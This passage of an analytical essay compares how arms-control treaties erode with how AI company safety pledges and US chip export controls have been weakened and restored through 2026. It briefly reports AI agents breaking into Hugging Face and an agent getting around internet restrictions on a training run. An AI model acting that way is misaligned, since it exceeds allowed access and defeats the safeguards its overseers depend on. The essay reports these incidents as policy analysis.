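The other members then worked around the Council. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself name those responsible for attacks in Syria. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) uses the torture ban to show that violations can lead international institutions to make decisions that develop a norm. The OPCW's new power fits that argument, since it came fourteen months after the attack on Khan Shaykhun and would probably not exist without Syria's violations. But losing its voting rights was no real penalty for a government fighting to survive.

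If unpunished violations spread, we would expect other states to have started using chemical weapons, and there is some evidence that they did. In March 2018 someone used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state. The United States has since accused Russian troops of using a choking agent in Ukraine. Russia denies both charges, as Syria denied its attacks. But no member has left the convention or claimed a right to use chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023.

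The rule survived Syria's breach, and most countries continued to comply. Syria's government accepted the rule only on paper. Rebels overthrew that government in December 2024, and the new authorities invited inspectors in.

### Technology overtakes the list

A ban can also fail without anybody breaking it. Governments agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to drop explosives from balloons or by similar new methods for five years. Aeroplanes soon made bombing practical, and when the ban came up for renewal in 1907, Germany and France refused to sign. The renewed ban was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it still formally binds the few states that ratified it. It has had no effect on air forces.

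Modern treaties often attach their rules to lists, which go out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals that members must declare and open to routine inspection. The Novichok family was not listed at the time of the Salisbury attack. Members added it in November 2019, the first change to the lists since the convention took effect in 1997. The omission did less harm than it might have because the convention also bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. That general ban covered Novichok and chlorine from the start.

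Control lists that depend on consensus are more fragile. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia has blocked many updates to the Wassenaar lists of sensitive exports. In 2024 the United States and several partners added controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment to their own laws without waiting for consensus.

The best-known solution to this problem comes from the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members meet every year and try to agree on changes by consensus. If they fail, they can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, which must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after official notification. The original text would have halved the use of CFCs, the main group of chemicals,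 by the end of the century. By 1992 the members had brought the date for a complete phase-out in rich countries forward to 1996.

The members have never needed to vote. A member that expects to lose a vote has little reason to hold out, which probably makes consensus easier. However, members cannot use this power to add a new chemical. That takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

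The protocol also restricts trade with outsiders. From 1990 members could not import the listed chemicals from countries that had not joined, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to those countries. They also stopped buying products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Staying out therefore meant losing suppliers and customers. By contrast, staying out of the INF Treaty left China free to build missiles that members could not. South Korea, whose factories depended on exports, joined the protocol in 1992. A fund paid poorer countries' costs of switching away from the chemicals, and every UN member had joined by 2009.

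Compliance has also recovered from a serious lapse. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again within a couple of years.

An AI agreement could use this procedure for a compute threshold. Suppose members set a new limit at each annual meeting, and it takes effect six months later. If training efficiency triples every year, the limit will be too high by a factor of 1.7 (the square root of 3) when it takes effect, and by a factor of 5.2 a year later, just before it is replaced. Members could correct most of this error by basing each limit on the efficiency they expect while it is in force. Without regular updates, the error would keep tripling every year.

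But the ozone case was unusually easy. Only a few chemical companies made CFCs, and they soon had substitutes to sell. No government thought its survival depended on CFCs. A major power is much less likely to let other countries outvote it on frontier AI. Amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the consent of all five recognised nuclear powers, and it has never happened. The trade measures would be hard to apply to software, which does not pass through customs, but they could work for chips.

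### The Non-Proliferation Treaty after three failed reviews

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it. Their 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft forward because he could see it would fail.

The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the conference's collapse mainly to a sentence in the draft agreement stating that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear facilities. Conference president Do Hung Viet then asked for a purely procedural agreement on improving the treaty's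 reviews, but according to Chatham House, Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well.

By then the nuclear powers had weakened the draft by removing language that called on them to begin disarmament talks. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists other deletions, including all expressions of concern about North Korea's weapons and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Sethi and Samudra (2026) describe how a paragraph on nuclear weapons shared with allies shrank to a mention of "existing and evolving" arrangements and then disappeared in the fourth draft. France had just announced plans to extend its nuclear cooperation to eight European countries.

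A failed review conference is not a reliable sign that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is in decline. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 ended without an agreed review, and the treaty kept working. In 1985, Washington and Moscow cooperated and the conference reached consensus, even though their arsenals were near their peak and Israel had recently destroyed an Iraqi reactor. Because 190 governments must agree, a conference can also fail over a quarrel between two of them that has nothing to do with the treaty.

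States' behaviour is more reassuring. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, points out that no country has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty since North Korea in 2003. In the 1960s many people expected far more nuclear powers than exist today. NTI's *Risky Business* says the treaty helped to avoid a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states, though nobody can know how many of those countries would have built a bomb.

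The weaker half of the treaty is the five recognised nuclear powers' promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All nuclear powers are now modernising their arsenals and some are enlarging them, so only the wording of the promise survives, and the 2026 draft would have diluted even that. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues that governments increasingly treat this promise as separate from other states' duty not to acquire the bomb, when the treaty was meant to link them. If that continues, non-nuclear states may ask what they receive for their restraint. Wan worries that members will stay in the treaty but that it will "fade into irrelevance".

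Iran's case adds to the danger. The IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. But Israel and the United States, both nuclear-armed and the latter a member of the treaty, bombed Iranian sites that were under inspection, while North Korea, which left the treaty and built a bomb, has not been attacked. A government deciding whether to stay in the treaty could conclude that it would be safer to leave and build a bomb.

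### Which theory the cases favour

The idea that unpunished violations spread fits the submarine rules but explains the Syrian and landmine cases less well. In Syria, a member broke a strong norm repeatedly for years without effective punishment, yet imitation was limited and always denied. In the landmine case, the violations that mattered were by Russia, which had never accepted the rule. Its neighbours left because they expected to fight an army that uses mines, so punishment of members had little to do with their decision.

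McKeown's emphasis on a powerful state fits the nuclear cases, in which the United States and Russia let treaties lapse and all five nuclear powers resisted disarmament language. The landmine withdrawals do not fit, because small and middle-sized countries led them.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction fits the cases best overall. Syria and its allies disputed the facts of the attacks but never the ban on gas, and the ban survived. Putin had questioned whether the INF Treaty's restrictions made sense at all before the dispute over the cruise missile became public, and the treaty collapsed. The distinction explains landmines less well. Poland and Finland argued that countries facing Russia needed an exception, not that every army should be free to use mines. That sounds like a dispute over application, which should have been less dangerous.

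Panke and Petersohn's 2016 paper helps explain the erosion of the mine ban. The ban applies "under any circumstances", which is too precise for a government to reinterpret, so when the Baltic states' circumstances changed, they could either obey or leave. Ukraine did neither and broke the rule while claiming to have suspended it. A vaguer ban might have kept all six countries formally in the treaty, but only by letting them lay mines. Drafters can reduce this drawback of precision with an adjustment procedure or an escalator clause.

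Percy and Sandholtz are right about prohibitions that rest on a wider moral and legal tradition, such as those on poison gas and torture. The prohibition on gas was generations old when Syria broke it, and other law on the treatment of civilians supported it. Their argument is less convincing for limits that two rivals negotiated. Nobody thought a 600-km missile was wrong in itself, so when the INF Treaty ended, no moral objection restrained anyone from building one. A cap on training compute would also lack moral force of its own, while a rule against helping terrorists make a biological weapon could draw on an existing prohibition.

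## How AI commitments have been weakened and restored

No AI treaty is old enough to have eroded, but two sets of AI commitments have already changed several times: the safety pledges that AI companies have published since 2023 and the restrictions that the United States has placed on AI chip exports since 2022. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction between disputing a norm and disputing its application helps sort these changes, but it leaves out the common case in which a company agrees that a norm is right and that it applies, and objects only to following it while competitors do not.

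### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, made safety pledges at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Four more joined later. Each promised that before the Paris summit in February 2025 it would publish a safety framework stating how severe a risk it would tolerate. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

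Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by about the time of the Paris summit, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. One of the twelve, Elon Musk's xAI, had published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took six. The eight companies that had not published a framework faced no penalty, because the pledges did not provide for one.

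The pledges gave outsiders a standard to appeal to. In March 2025, Google let the public use its Gemini 2.5 Pro model several weeks before publishing a safety report, saying the release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. They disagreed about whether an experimental release counts as a release under the pledge, but neither side said companies should be free to hide safety results.

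In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would announce publicly that it had done so. OpenAI was objecting to keeping strict safeguards when its competitors did not.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI. By October 2024, Anthropic had widened the exception so that it might lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

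In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Under the new policy, it would delay a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over them. In exchange, it offered regular risk reports and a published safety plan so that outsiders could compare its conduct with its goals.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping training while competitors carried on would not help anyone. The company argued that the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace, and that careful developers could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable, but he worried that without a fixed point at which the company must stop, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

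A simpler criticism is that the original promise mattered most in the situation that now excuses Anthropic from keeping it. Few people doubted that a company far ahead of its competitors could wait without falling behind.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the wider belief that a country must give up safeguards to stay ahead. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so the advantage gained by dropping safeguards soon disappears. The shrinking gap also weakens Anthropic's new pledge, because a company that rarely has a lasting lead will rarely have to pause.

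Anthropic objected to the burden of following the norm, but did not claim that developers may train models they cannot make safe. Still, its new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic had signed and which made no exception for competition. OpenAI had adopted its own exception ten months earlier, so Anthropic was partly following a trend. Panke and Petersohn expect unpunished violations to spread. Exceptions spread in much the same way here, although nobody had openly broken a promise first.

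### Pauses, evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic soon began asking the government to mandate measures it would no longer commit to alone. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company called for mandatory outside tests and an agency that could block dangerous models. Previously it had mostly asked for transparency. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

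After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down without waiting for the other. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent got around the internet restrictions on a training run. These pauses show that a company can withstand the consequences of stopping alone, at least for a few weeks and after a public failure.

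In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules. The other steps he proposed, limits agreed among companies and then among governments, would need others to take part.

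Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk endorsed the essay too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from release. Withholding releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal exercise.

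On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The accord is voluntary, although its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

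Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could both comply, then, even if one faced much easier tests. The accord does provide for checks, which the Seoul pledge assigned to nobody. But the pledge specified when companies should stop, and the accord does not say what level of risk should make them do so.

### Amodei's outline for a law

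In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would fill that gap. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further. Under the speed limit, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a stronger one (Common Dreams, 2026). The government could block models that failed their tests, but Amodei still rejects a halt.

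Anthropic has started to follow parts of the outline. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to its new models since mid-October, and that it has delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, until January. It will also wait 14 days after training a new model before using that model's work to improve later ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law, which suggests roughly how much delay Anthropic will accept before its competitors have to accept it too. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released two in November, the month it went public, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

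Some critics think the law would do too little. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in it would prevent a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that, because risk assessments are so unreliable, companies might continue as before with official approval. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's larger strategy of leading the industry so that others copy Anthropic's safety practices. He thinks it also makes competitors race harder towards superintelligence.

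### Can a conditional pledge erode?

Under its revised policy, Anthropic promises to pause only when it is well ahead of other developers, so continuing when it isn't would not break the promise. In that sense the policy is almost impossible to violate. Only one company at a time can be well ahead of all the others, so if every developer made the same promise, it would bind at most one of them, and none while the leaders were close together.

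A promise to stop if competitors also stop could bind everyone at once. The limits that Amodei wants companies to agree on would work this way, and embedded evaluators would help each company find out whether the others were complying. But such promises are fragile, because one defection releases everybody. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of defecting in any year, the arrangement would have a 59% chance of surviving the first year (0.9⁵) and a 21% chance of surviving three (0.9¹⁵).

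A company can erode a conditional pledge by claiming an exception without showing that its rivals had done anything to justify it, or by repeatedly widening the exception. Anthropic kept widening the exception to its promise to pause, so the promise eroded even though no one can point to a day when the company broke it.

Amodei wants to slow American companies without letting Chinese ones catch up, so he supports strict limits on the chips China can buy. The US government has not kept those limits steady either.

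### Four years of chip export controls

| Date | Change | Direction | What the US government disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | licences required to sell advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | new control | – |
| October 2023 | limits extended to chips redesigned to avoid them | tighter | nothing |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences and quotas for most of the world | tighter | nothing |
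| April 2025 | licences required for Nvidia's H20 chip | tighter | nothing |
| May 2025 | government announces it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | looser | cost, and application to friendly countries |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed for 15% of the revenue | looser | application to weaker chips |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed for a 25% charge | looser | cost, and application to older chips |
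| November 2026 | licences required to supply large data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies | tighter | nothing |

After the first export rule, Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections to other chips. The Commerce Department closed that loophole in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed the much slower H20.

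Two important allies joined the American controls in 2023. Japan restricted 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment from July, and the Netherlands required licences for some of ASML's advanced machines from September. Neither has fully matched the American rules. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that US senators have proposed compelling both countries to do so.

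**The Diffusion Rule.** In January 2025, the Biden administration announced licensing rules for most of the world to stop China from getting chips through third countries. Close allies and small orders were exempt. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models and was the first American attempt to control exports of frontier models directly. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

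Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, because it burdened American companies and offended countries outside the top tier. The rule stayed on the books for another eighteen months, as the domestic equivalent of what Levy and colleagues call a dead letter. The Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

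**The H20 and H200.** The April 2025 restriction on H20 sales to China left Nvidia no time to sell its inventory, and Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025) reports that the company wrote off $4.5 billion. The US government reversed the restriction within months. In December, President Trump also approved sales of the H200, which does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped this would slow China's efforts to make its own chips, while the newer Blackwell chips remained banned.

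The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such exports with case-by-case review. Its conditions cap a chip's shipments to China at half the quantity sold for use in the United States and require the buyer to screen its own customers.

The US government never disputed the norm that China should not have the best American chips. But the 25% charge made the export control seem less vital to security, because governments do not usually sell exceptions to rules they consider vital. The charge also made it harder to ask Dutch and Japanese companies to keep giving up sales.

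**Rented computing.** The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that will rent more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100s. At 40% of full speed, those chips would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so a Chinese company could still train a fairly large model without the data centre crossing the limit.

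That month, Malaysia's government said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. China threatened countermeasures. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States was about to expire, according to NDTV.

### Smuggling, renting and Chinese chips

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The central estimate is under 1% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has since counted worldwide. But if those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two days.

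More recent evidence suggests that the leaks continued. Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* cites a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents, which found projects that depend on restricted Nvidia chips and are worth over $3 billion, including buildings and power. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies used banned Blackwell chips to develop their latest models. It also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that computing rented abroad will make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. This renting was largely legal until November.

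Enforcement was also slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, in 2024, but had not put it on the US trade blacklist by mid-November 2026. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the new rule came four days after his resignation.

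Huang had long argued that the controls were backfiring. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. He later said it had fallen to zero. Huang had an obvious interest in selling more chips, and his figures for Nvidia's losses don't show how good the replacements were. But Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers based in China still brought Nvidia $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, about 8% of its revenue.

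Chinese chipmakers have not filled the gap either. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Companies smuggle American chips or rent them in Malaysia, which they would have little reason to do if Chinese chips were good and plentiful enough.

But the Chinese government seems willing to accept a shortage to end its dependence on American suppliers. When Washington loosened its control, Beijing partly replaced it with one of its own. Tehran Times' *Jensen Huang’s exit leaves a much bigger story unexplained*, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large shipments to the mainland. That is three times the official's estimate of Huawei's output for 2025.

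### Does flexibility keep a commitment alive?

Finland and Poland could not adjust the landmine ban to their circumstances, so they left it. Anthropic wrote its first pledge before anyone knew which safeguards would work or how close its competitors would be. If it had been unable to revise the pledge, it might have abandoned the whole policy. Instead it kept publishing risk reports, and seven months later it agreed to admit outside evaluators. The Commerce Department likewise extended its controls to rented computing with a single rule, whereas treaty members might have argued about the change for years.

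Whoever decides whether to relax a commitment usually gains from relaxing it. Anthropic widened the exception to its promise to pause as its models became more capable, which is when the promise was supposed to matter. The US government's reversals on chip exports to China may have been worse than either a steady ban or steady sales. Each threat of a cutoff gave China another reason to build its own chips, and in the meantime it could buy American ones whenever the controls were relaxed.

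Flexibility in a commitment seems to do less harm when other parties have a say in changes. Members of the Montreal Protocol adjust their limits together, and the naval powers of the 1930s had to notify one another before building bigger ships. But Anthropic didn't need outside approval for its new policy, and the H200 sales didn't need approval from any ally.

Amodei's proposed law would take part of that decision away from companies, because the government could block a dangerous model regardless of what the company's rivals were doing. He says getting such a law passed will be one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI doubts this. He notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted so far, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic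 danger. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.
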